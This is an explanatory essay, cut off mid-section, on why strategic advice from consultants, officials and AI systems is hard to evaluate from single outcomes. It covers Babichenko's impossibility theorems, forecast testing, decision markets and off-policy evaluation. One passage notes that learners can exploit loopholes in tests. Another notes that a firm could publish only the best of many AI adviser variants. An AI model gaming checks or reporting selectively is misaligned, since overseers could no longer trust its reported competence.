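# Evaluating long-range strategic advice when each decision has one outcome

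## Why one result says little about a strategic decision

A strategic decision is a choice with large, delayed effects that is hard to reverse and rarely recurs under the same conditions. Company boards, governments and military commanders make such decisions with help from advisers such as consultants, civil servants, staff officers and, recently, AI systems. An adviser recommends an option, which someone else may or may not take. Evaluating the advice means asking whether the recommended option was better than the alternatives. There is little evidence for judging this, because each decision leads to only one course of events, its trajectory, which depends partly on luck. The counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under the option not taken, never occurs.

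Intel's managers made a strategic decision in 1985 when they gave up making memory chips, the business the company had grown on, and staked its future on microprocessors. The British government made one in 2003 when it kept the pound instead of adopting the euro. General Eisenhower made one in June 1944 when he sent the Normandy landings ahead on a doubtful weather forecast instead of waiting about two weeks for the next suitable tides.

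Strategic decisions differ from routine ones in their ties to other decisions as well as in size. In *Special Issue Introduction*, Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger (2018) summarise the argument they made about business in their essay *What Makes a Decision Strategic?* They argue that a strategic decision is tied to the organisation's other current choices, to the choices of other actors, and to decisions at other times. Intel's exit from memory made sense only alongside its plans for processors. It was also a response to Japanese competitors, who would respond in turn, and it determined much of what the company could do in the following decade. A shop that sets the price of bread for a week faces few such ties and can try another price the week after.

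### The decision and its result

Decision analysis, which took shape in the 1960s, separates the quality of a decision from the quality of its result. A decision's quality depends on the available options and information, the goals and the reasoning when someone makes it. The result also depends on other events. Insuring a factory against fire is not a mistake just because the factory never burns. People often rate a decision by a result that chance produced, which psychologists call outcome bias.

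Statisticians call the result that would follow from each option a potential outcome. Let Y(a) be the potential outcome of option a, and Y(b) that of option b. The benefit of choosing a over b is Y(a) − Y(b). Once the decision-maker has taken a, an observer can learn Y(a) but not Y(b), and so cannot calculate the benefit. Better record-keeping would not help, because the decision-maker never took b.

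Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, makes the same point with a political example. A government adopts one policy while the opposition proposes another, and the public sees only the consequences of the government's policy. If things go badly, the government can always claim that the opposition's policy would have been worse, and no observation can refute this.

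*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that a person's preferences can coherently depend on both what happened and what would have happened under the other option, as they do for someone who minds regret. Such a person cannot judge even how well her chosen option turned out, by her own standards, without knowing what the other option would have led to.

### A worked example

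Suppose that a result is either success or failure, that option a succeeds with probability 0.6, and that option b succeeds with probability 0.5. Option a is better, and an adviser who recommends it gives good advice. If the two results are independent, multiplying the probabilities gives four kinds of case:

| | b would succeed | b would fail |
|---|---|---|
| **a would succeed** | 30% | 30% |
| **a would fail** | 20% | 20% |

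In half of all cases, the choice makes no difference. In 30%, the better option succeeds where the inferior one would have failed. In the remaining 20%, the decision-maker follows good advice and fails where the inferior option would have succeeded. Nobody can identify those cases afterwards, because an observer sees only that the better option failed. That happens 40% of the time, and in half of those failures the inferior option would have failed too.

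The 20% figure assumes that the two options succeed or fail independently, which is often a poor assumption. If a recession would make both options fail, b might succeed only when a does too, and the 20% falls to zero. If the options are opposite bets, say on a high and a low oil price, it can rise as far as 40%. The average advantage of a is 0.1 in all these cases. Since no one ever sees both results of the same decision, no one can tell from a record of results alone which case applied.

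A single outcome should change confidence in the advice only slightly if the question is whether a's true chance of success is 0.6 or 0.5. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. For a success, the ratio is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, which moves an observer who began at even odds to about 55% confidence that the true chance is 0.6. For a failure, the ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which moves the same observer down to about 44%.

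Even this small shift concerns only option a, because the ratio compares two hypotheses about a's chance of success and does not change our estimate of b's. Someone certain that a had a 0.6 chance would still need to know that b had only a 0.5 chance before calling the recommendation a good one.

### Separate obstacles

Luck is only part of the reason one result is weak evidence about a strategic decision. A longer record would reduce the effect of luck, but it would not fix the other problems.

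The likelihood ratio of 1.2 reflects the role of chance in a single outcome. More cases can reduce this problem, because the ratios from independent, comparable cases multiply. But when each ratio is this close to 1, it takes many cases to distinguish skill from luck.

Studying more decisions does not solve the problem of the missing counterfactual in the same way. Even a thousand decisions show only the results of the options taken. Babichenko notes that if a decision-maker and a rival adviser each simply choose what they think best, the observed data cannot show whether following the adviser would have left everyone better off. People instead compare a country with similar countries or with its own past, but Babichenko calls these comparisons debatable because it is often unclear which country or period is the most similar. Someone judging Britain's 2003 choice could compare Britain with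 Sweden, which also kept its own currency, or with the Netherlands, which did not, but neither country shows how Britain would have fared with the euro.

The results of a strategic decision can also take years to appear. Intel made a loss in 1986 but dominated the market for personal-computer processors in the 1990s, so whether its 1985 decision looks good depends on when one judges it. Meanwhile, strategists go without correction. Nanda, who wrote *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*, studies the inner workings of AI models, a field where experiments soon expose mistakes. He thinks the lack of feedback is a large part of what makes strategic thinking hard, and warns that success in research is only moderate evidence of skill at strategy. Delay is a further problem in evaluating AI advisers because developers replace their models within months. By the time a ten-year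 decision has played out, nobody will be using the model that advised on it.

Strategic decisions have few comparable cases. A bank decides on thousands of loans a year under much the same rules, whereas a country chooses its currency perhaps once in a generation. A decision is strategic because of its ties to other choices, rivals and history, and these differ from one case to the next. Firms' own labels are also a poor guide to which decisions belong in a sample. Leiblein and colleagues describe a classification by Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony that includes "hyped" decisions, single choices that a firm calls strategic though they are not, and "hidden" decisions, which are strategic though nobody calls them so. An evaluator who collects whatever firms have labelled strategic will gather many hyped decisions and miss the hidden ones.

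When people disagree about goals, even full knowledge of both potential outcomes might not show whether a decision was right. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called the problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of science. They held that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good, that policies cannot be meaningfully correct or false, and that talk of "optimal solutions" needs severe qualifications. That may be too strong for a company whose owners all want profit, or for a commander who must take a beach. But it fits the euro decision rather well. A voter who prized national control of interest rates and a voter who prized cheaper trade could have agreed on every consequence and still disagreed about whether the government chose rightly. In Babichenko's model everyone values results alike, so this problem does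 not arise.

Finally, someone other than the adviser usually carries out the advice. A sound plan can fail because a division manager underfunded it, and able people can make a weak plan succeed by fixing it as they go. In *The four categories of decision making*, Rosenzweig treats strategic decisions as those in which people can influence the outcome and must also outperform rivals, and he argues that winning then requires an unusual degree of self-belief. If he is right, an adviser who sounds certain may improve the result by making the client more determined, without having picked the better option. A record of successes would then reflect both the quality of the choices and the effort put into carrying them out.

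### Why chess and mathematics are easier to judge

Chess mostly avoids these obstacles. The rules fix the goal, the result arrives within hours, and the board shows almost everything relevant about the position. To compare two moves, an evaluator can have strong programs play on from each one a thousand times. Evaluating a mathematical proof requires no repetition. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, accepts a valid proof regardless of who wrote it or whether they found it by luck, and rejects an invalid one.

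Such checks matter for building AI systems as well as for judging them. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) attributes the superhuman play of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, to rules that determined the winner without error. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, trained on millions of problems using Lean to check its proofs, and by 2024 it had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The same paper lists strategy, along with science, law and medicine, as a field where people can no longer reliably grade work that surpasses their own. The difference between these fields and games or formal proofs is one of degree. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), games and formal checks are more reliable than a model's opinion of its own answers, but a learner can still exploit loopholes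 in the rules or gaps in the tests.

AI systems may still be good at strategy, since a skill can exist without a test that reveals it. Famous human strategists have never been tested the way chess players routinely are, over many games with clear results.

### What superhuman strategic competence would mean

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on the risks of advanced AI, calls an AI agent "strategically superhuman" if it is better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Strategic action here involves the skills of leading chief executives, officers and statesmen, such as predicting how people will behave, persuading them, building coalitions, and gathering resources under plans that run for years.

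An adviser needs less than that, since others do the acting. For advice, superhuman strategic competence can mean that an AI system's recommendations lead to better results, on average over a stated class of strategic decisions, than those of the best available human group given the same information and time. If m is the option the system recommends in a given case and h is the option the humans recommend, the average of Y(m) − Y(h) must be above zero, with results valued by the goals of whoever has to decide. When the two recommendations agree, the difference is zero and the case provides no evidence about who is better. When they differ, the decision-maker can follow only one, so either Y(m) or Y(h) is unobserved.

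The human baseline also changes. In the discussion below the essay, one reader pointed out that AI tools make people better strategists, and so harder to outperform. A claim of superiority therefore has to specify whether the human group may use AI, and which AI.

*Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* acknowledges that high-level strategy has "sparse or absent feedback from reality" and relies on human evaluation, but suggests that it is continuous with lower-level strategy, which is easier to train. This gives some reason to hope that evidence from easier tasks will apply to harder ones, though how well success at lower-level strategy predicts success at high-level strategy is an empirical question.

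The idea of a machine that advises on strategic decisions is old. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) recounts that in 1943 Alan Turing told Claude Shannon he wanted only a mediocre artificial brain, like that of a telephone company president, which could advise whether to buy or sell. The paper also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asking what prevents an AI from running his company much better than he does.

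Institutions have begun to consult AI systems without waiting to learn how good their strategic advice is. The Dubai Media Office announced in *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade* that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the United Arab Emirates cabinet and the boards of federal bodies and government companies from January 2026. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes it as holding those seats. *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that over two thirds of top executives used AI regularly, but only for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter did not use it at all. The responses date from between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. These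 figures don't distinguish routine uses, such as drafting letters, from strategic ones, such as choosing markets.

Political leaders are guarded about how far they rely on such advice. In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, cited Google's Gemini in a dispute over whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend cabinet meetings, and opposition politicians answered with Gemini responses of their own. Lee said he had used it to check legal facts, not to decide how to govern (Yi 2026, *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*). One opponent accused him of framing his question to get the reply he wanted, while the American president told journalists that he uses AI but declined to say how (Han 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). Some AI safety researchers are preparing for much heavier reliance. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely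 defer to AIs?* considers handing AI systems nearly all the work of managing the dangers of AI, including strategic decisions, and requires them to have sound judgement in domains where feedback is poor or non-existent.

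## Mathematical limits on testing a decision-maker from observed results

A single result does not show whether a government or chief executive judges better than an adviser, but a long record of decisions might. Babichenko asks when such a record is enough if one side always decides and the other only advises. In each period of his model, the decision-maker picks one of several options (called arms in the literature) and the adviser recommends one. An outside observer sees the choice, the recommendation and the result of the chosen option.

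One party knows everything the other knows plus something more, and the extra knowledge sometimes changes which option is best. The observer has to work out from the record which party is better informed, without knowing what kind of information either has.

### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose the decision-maker and the adviser are both sincere, so each chooses or recommends the option they think is best. In Babichenko's example for this case, a safe option always yields 2, and a risky option yields 3 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. The risky option is better when its chance of success exceeds one half. That chance varies from period to period, and the parties have some information about it.

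The example describes two possible worlds. The adviser is better informed in world A, and the decision-maker is better informed in world D. Three situations occur equally often in each world. The fractions below are the parties' estimates of the risky option's chance of success.

| Situation | World A: decision-maker | World A: adviser | World D: decision-maker | World D: adviser | What the observer sees |
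|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/5 | 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | Both pick safe |
| 2 | 2/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | Decision-maker picks safe, adviser recommends risky |
| 3 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 3/5 | Both pick risky |

The better-informed party's estimate is always correct, while the other party's is an average over the situations that party cannot tell apart. In world A the decision-maker cannot tell situation 1 from situation 2, so she puts the chance at 2/5, the average of 0 and 4/5. In world D the adviser cannot tell situation 2 from situation 3, so he puts it at 3/5, the average of 2/5 and 4/5.

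The observed record is the same in both worlds. In 1/3 of periods, the adviser and the decision-maker both pick the safe option, and the result is 2. In another 1/3, the adviser recommends the risky option but the decision-maker takes the safe one, and the result is again 2. In the remaining 1/3, both pick the risky option. It succeeds four times in five, so the observer sees a result of 3 in 4/15 of all periods and a result of 1 in 1/15.

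But the advice that the decision-maker overruled was good in world A and bad in world D. In situation 2 of world A, the risky option would have averaged 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, a gain of 0.6 over the safe one. In world D it would have averaged 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, a loss of 0.2. Always following the adviser would have raised the overall average from 2.2 to 2.4 in world A and lowered it to about 2.13 in world D. Even a million more periods would not distinguish the two worlds, because both produce the same observed frequencies.

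When the decision-maker takes the risky option on the adviser's recommendation, it succeeds 80% of the time in both worlds. A consultant could truthfully advertise that figure, but a client would learn nothing from it about the advice that earlier clients rejected.

### Identifying the better-informed party at the price of bad decisions

Oddly, the observer can test the two parties better when they care only about winning his approval than when they are sincere. Babichenko focuses on what he calls scoring tests, in which the observer gives each period a number based only on what he saw and averages the numbers. He judges the decision-maker better informed if the average is positive and the adviser better informed if it is negative, and he decides in advance who wins a tie. Babichenko's Theorem 1 shows that a scoring test can identify the better-informed party if both commit to their picks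 at the same time, even when the options and the information change from period to period.

His score turns the contest into a matching game. If the recommendation matches the choice, the score is the result of the chosen option. Otherwise, it is minus that result divided by n − 1, where n is the number of options. The decision-maker therefore tries to match, while the adviser tries to avoid a match, and the decision-maker wins ties.

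In one example, a coin flip in each period decides which of two options is worth 9 and which is worth 1. The decision-maker's score is the value of the option she picks, counted as positive if the adviser recommended that option and negative if not. If only the adviser knows how the coin fell, she can do no better than pick each option half the time. The adviser then recommends the option worth 1, so she scores −9 half the time and 1 the other half. Her average is −4, and the adviser wins. If she also knows how the coin fell, she can pick the option worth 9 one time in ten. Her average score is then zero whichever option the adviser recommends, because 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1, and she wins ties.

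The test works, but the decision-maker wins it by choosing the worse option nine times in ten. She averages 1.8 per period, when always choosing the better option would give her 9. An adviser likewise wins by recommending the worse option. In Babichenko's general version, where the better option is worth K and the other is worth 1, the decision-maker chooses the better option with probability 1/(K + 1).

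By Theorem 2, when there are two options and choices are simultaneous, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half of the welfare the decision-maker could achieve by choosing sincerely. Half is a very low standard because she could reach it by tossing a coin.

The proof uses a safe option worth 100 and a risky one that pays 1,000,000 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. If either party had a pick that was best whatever the information, that party's behaviour would reveal nothing, so a working test must make the decision-maker choose at random between the options. Babichenko shows that her probability of taking the risky option can then change only gradually with its chance of success. When that chance is 1%, the risky option is worth about 10,000 on average, and to get more than half of that she must take it more than half the time. When the chance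 is zero, she will still take it about half the time, even though it is certain to pay 1 and the safe option pays 100.

The test may also need a long record. In a version that ends after T periods, the observer picks the decision-maker unless the total score falls below −T^(3/4). Babichenko's proof that a better-informed adviser will win applies once T reaches 16/δ⁴, where δ is the average score per period that the adviser can secure in his own favour. In the coin-flip example δ is 4, so the condition is met from the first period. If δ were 0.1, the proof would require 160,000 periods, though a sharper proof might require fewer.

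A test that is not a scoring test can avoid the welfare limit. The observer could run the contest only in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and reward the decision-maker for good results in all other periods. The contest periods never run out, but they become so rare (100 of the first 10,000) that bad choices in them barely reduce average welfare. Babichenko proves that a test of this kind identifies the better-informed party with a probability as close to 1 as the observer likes, with no loss of welfare in the long run. A government would probably not adopt it for strategic decisions, because someone would have to be willing to choose badly on purpose in the contest periods, and the choice of a currency might fall in one of them.

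### When one party moves after the other

The two parties rarely choose simultaneously. Babichenko thinks it is more natural for an opposition to respond to what the government has done, and consultants and AI advisers normally give their advice before the client decides. By Theorem 3, if either party sees the other's choice before making its own, no scoring test can identify the better-informed party in general, even if the same situation repeats forever and the observer tolerates any amount of bad decision-making.

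According to the last step of the proof, a working test would need a score that changes sign exactly where one option stops being better than the other. That point depends on the results of both options, but the score can depend only on the result of the chosen option, because the observer never sees the other result.

There is an exception when one option is risky and the other is safe, with a result the observer always knows, as when a manager accepts or rejects projects as they arrive. A scoring test then works if the adviser speaks first. The score is zero when the decision-maker takes the safe option. When she takes the risky one, the score is the adviser's regret, which is how much more the alternative yields than the option the adviser recommended. With a safe option worth 2, an adviser who said "safe" has a regret of 1 when the project yields 3 and −1 when it yields 1. The signs are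 reversed for an adviser who said "risky". A positive average score favours the decision-maker, and a zero or negative average favours the adviser.

This test also gives the decision-maker a reason to choose badly. If she knows more than her adviser, she will take up a bad project he recommended in order to prove him wrong, and turn down a good one to avoid proving him right.

If the decision-maker moves first, even this exception disappears. An adviser may know that the decision-maker was wrong to play safe, but he cannot demonstrate it because the risky project never went ahead. For this order, Babichenko also proves that no test for which the contest has an equilibrium, whether or not it is a scoring test, can both identify the better-informed party and lead the decision-maker to choose well in every period. His proof constructs one world in which the adviser knows more than the decision-maker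 and another in which the adviser knows nothing but can copy the knowledgeable adviser without detection. Whether some more general test could identify the better-informed party while tolerating bad decisions is an open question.

### Changes that remove the obstacle

The problem would disappear if the observer could see the results of both options or knew exactly what information each party might have. Babichenko also describes two changes that institutions could make in practice.

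One solution is to require forecasts. Both parties state what result they expect from the option the decision-maker picks, and an adviser who does not yet know her pick gives a forecast for each option. The observer then favours the party whose forecasts have the smaller average squared error. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, so the better-informed party should win. Forecasts work where recommendations fail because they concern a result that the observer will see. Babichenko remarks that shrewd politicians often prefer to talk about the consequences of options that were not tried.

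In worlds A and D, however, forecasts would not be enough if both parties kept choosing sincerely. In world A, they would agree on every forecast the observer could check: 2 for the safe option, and 2.6 for the risky one in situation 3. The adviser's extra knowledge concerns situations 1 and 2, where the decision-maker does not take the risky option. In world D, the adviser's own estimate would lead him to forecast 2.2 in situation 3, against the decision-maker's 2.6. But if he understood how her information worked, he could infer from her choice that the chance was 4/5 and match her forecast. To expose him, she would sometimes have to take the risky option when she thought it worse. Babichenko's parties would do so because they want only to win, and the observer could confine the resulting losses to rare contest periods, as before. The observer would also have to award ties to the adviser,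 because a less-informed decision-maker could otherwise avoid defeat indefinitely by choosing the safe option.

The other change is to let the two parties take turns in charge and compare the results. In world A the adviser would average 2.4 when in charge and the decision-maker 2.2, while in world D the figures would be about 2.13 and 2.2. Taking turns encourages good decisions as well as revealing who makes them, but it takes time. For the gap between the averages to reach twice its standard error, a common rough threshold for ruling out luck, each party would need about 80 periods in charge in world A and about 850 in world D. Elections also put rival parties in charge at different times, but conditions change and the parties make far fewer major decisions than this test would need.

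This analysis assumes a long series of independent periods, in which no decision alters the options available later, and results that arrive at once. Strategic decisions usually violate both conditions. Relaxing them would do little to help the observer, since the impossibility results hold even when the record is endless and the situation never changes, and Babichenko expects delayed results to make inference even harder. The model also assumes that one party knows everything the other does. A finance ministry and a consultancy, or a general and an AI system, would more often each know things the other did not, and it would then be unclear what the observer was trying to identify. Real advisers also fall somewhere between being sincere and caring only about winning, so neither half of the analysis describes them exactly.

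### Forecasters who know nothing

If forecasts are the remedy, an observer must be able to tell an informed forecaster from an ignorant one. Game theorists had earlier found this surprisingly hard. A natural test is calibration, meaning that it should rain on about 70% of the days when a forecaster gave rain a 70% chance. But Pomatto (2019), in *Testable Forecasts*, reports that Foster and Vohra devised a method in 1998 that lets someone who knows nothing about the weather pass this test however the weather turns out.

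Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that the problem extends beyond calibration. If a test produces a result in finite time and is unlikely to fail a forecaster who states the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can also pass it with high probability on every possible sequence of outcomes. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. Whatever probabilities govern the outcomes, a forecaster who stated them would probably pass. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games between two opponents, then implies that an ignorant forecaster can randomize her forecasts so that she will probably pass whatever nature does.

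Pomatto gives an example of how simple the trick can be. Suppose a forecaster passes if she gave the actual sequence of outcomes a higher probability than some benchmark forecast did. She picks one possible sequence at random, declares it impossible, and spreads the benchmark's probability for it over all the others. She then beats the benchmark on every sequence except the one she ruled out. With ten yes-or-no outcomes there are 1,024 sequences, so she passes with probability at least 1,023/1,024.

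Some tests avoid this problem, but each has a limitation. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. By Sandroni's theorem, such a test cannot also guarantee a verdict in finite time. Pomatto shows that finite tests can work if everyone accepts a sufficiently restrictive theory of how the outcomes arise, for example that they follow certain kinds of stable statistical process. Weather forecasters may have such a theory, but people who forecast the consequences of wars and mergers generally do not.

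Comparing two forecasters is easier than testing one. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) showed that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one within a fixed time and to any desired precision. The test uses the likelihood ratio between the two experts' forecasts. It requires no theory of the process and no forecasts about events that did not happen. An uninformed expert can still escape detection by making forecasts close to the informed expert's, but choosing the wrong expert then matters less.

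How long this takes depends on how far the forecasts differ. If one expert always says 60%, the other always says 50%, and the truth is 60%, it typically takes about 150 independent cases for the ratio to reach 20 to 1. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) proved in *On Comparison Of Experts* that a test that never ranks the wrong expert first must stay undecided whenever neither expert rules out anything the other considers possible. Barreras and colleagues (2019), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, replace the verdict with a contract that only informed experts accept. The contract does this by pitting the experts' forecasts against each other and exploiting their uncertainty about what the others know, and it works even if the observer will see just one outcome.

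These comparisons depend on both experts forecasting the same events, whose outcomes everyone then sees. They also reward each expert for giving her best forecast. Babichenko contrasts this with his own setting, where a scoring test that identifies the better decision-maker gives her an incentive to make bad decisions.

### Forecasts that steer the decision

A further difficulty arises when the forecasts determine the choice, as they do if a board asks an adviser what each option would lead to and then takes the most promising one. These are conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if the organisation takes a given option. The economist Robin Hanson proposed collecting them through a decision market, in which experts bet on the result of each option and the organisers cancel the bets on options they do not take.

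In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) illustrate the flaw with the example of a manager who must hire one of two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes A's chance is 70% and agrees with the figure for B, so she can earn money only by correcting the forecast for A. But if she reports honestly, the manager will hire B and cancel the bets on A. She therefore pretends B is incompetent and pushes B's forecast below 70%. The manager hires A, the expert profits from her correction, and nobody can check her false forecast for B because B was not hired.

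Othman and Sandholm formalised this problem in 2010 and showed that if the manager always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can give every expert in such a market a reason to be honest. Chen and colleagues extended the result, showing that strict incentives for honesty are possible if and only if the decision rule gives every option some chance of selection, whatever the forecasts are.

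They divide each score by the probability of the option that the manager took. Suppose she commits to hiring the favourite with probability 0.95 and the other developer with probability 0.05. Scores for the favourite are multiplied by about 1.05 and scores for the other by 20, so every forecast has the same expected weight whoever the favourite is. Under squared-error scoring, correcting the forecast for A from 60% to 70% raises the expert's score by 0.01 on average. Moving the forecast for B from 80% to a false 65% lowers it by 0.0225 on average, and the expert can no longer avoid that loss by changing who gets the job.

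The manager must keep this commitment, though, and hire the developer she thinks worse one time in twenty. Reducing that chance raises the possible payout, which grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Chen and colleagues call such a commitment "simply not credible behavior" for a manager who prefers faster developers. It is even less credible for a cabinet, which would have to promise a small chance of starting a war that its advisers opposed.

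Some arrangements need less randomness. According to Chen and colleagues, Othman and Sandholm also found that a single expert can have an incentive to reveal honestly which option the decision-maker would prefer, though not every probability behind it. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) covers experts who all report at once, without seeing one another's forecasts. Under certain conditions, each expert is unsure enough about the others' reports that every option seems possible, so the decision-maker can follow a fixed rule. These results apply to experts who care only about their scores, but strategic advisers often have a stake in the decision itself, which Chen and colleagues leave out of their model.

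### Estimating an untried strategy from old records

Suppose that incentives are not a problem and that the adviser is a computer program whose choice in any situation anyone can look up. An evaluator could then try to use records of other people's decisions to estimate how well the program's strategy would have done. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from the results of actions, call this off-policy evaluation.

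The standard method gives each past record an importance weight. For each decision in the record, the evaluator divides the probability that the new strategy would have made that choice by the probability that the actual decision-maker would have made it, then multiplies the ratios for all the decisions to get the weight. Records that resemble what the new strategy would have done count for more, and the weighted average of the records' results estimates the strategy's value. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, note that this estimate is unbiased even when the records show only part of each situation.

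Because probabilities multiply across decisions, long sequences leave few usable records. If each record contains ten yes-or-no decisions made by coin flip, and a strategy prescribes one definite answer at every step, a record matches the strategy at all ten steps with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A matching record has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and every other record has a weight of zero. An evaluator with 10,000 records would be relying on about ten of them. With twenty decisions, only about 1 record in a million would match.

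Guo and colleagues prove that the error of such estimates can grow in proportion to 2^H, where H is the number of decisions. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the variance of the weights is 2.8 for four decisions, 256 for sixteen and 5.8 billion for sixty-four.

The problem is severe even in medicine, which has far better records than strategy. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) applied the method to AI treatment strategies using the records of 500 patients. After weighting, the records provided about as much information on the main strategy as two patients would have, and one patient accounted for two thirds of the total weight. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) examined treatments to prevent blood clots after a stroke, and its 44,894 patients provided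 as much information as 94 would have.

Coin-flip records contain plenty of information about each separate step, since half of them agree with the strategy at any one decision, but few agree at every decision. If each record describes the situation so fully that nothing earlier matters for what happens next, an evaluator can in effect join the first half of one record to the second half of another. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) does this by weighting situations instead of whole histories, so that the weights no longer multiply with every decision. A chess position comes close to meeting this condition, but diplomacy also depends on what a rival remembers and intends, which no archive records fully. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) proves that when the underlying situation is hidden and past decision-makers acted on their memory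 of earlier events, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. This can happen even if every option always had at least a one-in-six chance of being chosen and the evaluator knows exactly how those people made their choices.

Another way to reduce the amount of data needed is to treat a whole plan as one decision. If past leaders had flipped a coin once every five steps to choose between two fixed plans, a ten-step record would contain two decisions instead of ten, and one in four such records would match a given strategy. Guo and colleagues show that the worst-case error then grows with the number of plans instead of the number of steps. This suits strategic decisions, which often commit an organisation to a plan for years, but it helps only with strategies made up of plans that people have already tried. Other researchers evaluate only small departures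 from existing practice, which *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) calls policies "adjacent" to the status quo. An AI system that mostly agreed with experienced executives would be the easiest to evaluate this way, but also the least likely to be much better than they are.

Importance weights also require the probability of each past choice, and they cannot be used to evaluate a new strategy that would do something past decision-makers never did. Decision markets need every option to have some chance of selection for a similar reason, since a forecast about an option's outcome can be scored only if that option is chosen. A hospital can estimate the probability of a treatment choice from how often its doctors gave a drug to similar patients. Eisenhower decided only once whether to go ahead with the Normandy landings on the weather forecast, so the probability that he would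 have waited cannot be estimated from historical records.

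## What long records of firms, investors and generals reveal about skill and luck

Boards, investors and historians routinely infer skill from historical results, sometimes thousands of them. Most historical records contain no forecasts that an evaluator could score, and no periods in which rival advisers took turns in charge. How much anyone can infer from the results depends partly on arithmetic.

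### How many decisions it takes

Suppose an evaluator could mark every past decision right or wrong, which the missing counterfactual normally prevents. Each decision is a choice between two options, a guesser is right half the time, and the decisions are independent. The evaluator wants a test that a guesser has a 5% chance of passing and a skilled adviser an 80% chance. If the skilled adviser is right with probability p, the number of decisions needed is approximately

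n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%.

| Adviser's true success rate | Decisions needed | Years at four major decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 154 |
| 60% | 153 | 38 |
| 70% | 37 | 9 |

The adviser with a 60% success rate must get about 87 of the 153 decisions right to pass. Few chief executives or ministers stay in office for 38 years, and AI models remain in use for far less time. Halving the adviser's edge over guessing roughly quadruples the required length of the record, because the formula squares that edge.

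Showing that an AI system is better than the best humans takes even more evidence, because the evaluator has to estimate two success rates instead of comparing one with a known 50%. If the system is right 65% of the time and the humans 60%, and they advise on different cases, the same standards of proof require about 1,160 decisions from each.

### Winners chosen after the event

These figures apply if the evaluator picked the adviser before looking at the record. More often, people notice an adviser because the record is good. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin flips, on average one of them will get all ten right, because each has a (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance. Someone who met only that person would correctly calculate that a guesser had less than a one in a thousand chance of doing so well, but would wrongly conclude that the person had skill.

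The problem remains when some advisers have real skill. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 advisers are right 60% of the time and the other 900 are guessing. After ten decisions, the expected number of perfect records is 0.6 among the skilled advisers and 0.9 among the guessers, so a perfect record is more likely to belong to a guesser. A company could deliberately produce the same effect by running a thousand variants of an AI adviser on past cases and publishing the best result.

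Denrell and Fang (2010) argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a product becoming a huge hit, may be a sign of poor judgement. Suppose that 1,000 new products include 10 future hits, and that 100 of the products show a promising sign, including 6 of the hits. A forecaster who understands that the sign is weak predicts no hits and makes 10 mistakes. One who trusts the sign predicts 100 hits and makes 98 mistakes, with 94 false alarms and 4 missed hits. Yet only the second forecaster correctly predicts any hits, so only the second can be credited with foreseeing one. Denrell and Fang found this pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists, where those with better records on extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall.

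Payoffs matter in a strategic decision as well as accuracy. Suppose backing a product costs 1, a hit returns 30, and six of 100 promising products become hits. An investor who backs all 100 is wrong about 94 of them but spends 100 and gets back 180. To judge whether a bold adviser was reckless, an evaluator therefore needs to know what each success and failure would have cost or earned, but business histories seldom include the failures.

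### Firms that stay on top

Books about successful companies usually start with a group of winners and look for what they have in common. In *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012) examined the separate question of whether winners had done anything that luck could not explain, using data on US companies from 1965 to 2008. They ranked firms by return on assets (profit relative to what the firm owns) and by Tobin's q (the firm's market value relative to the cost of replacing its assets). They modeled luck as a Markov chain, a random process in which a firm's rank next year depends only on its rank this year.

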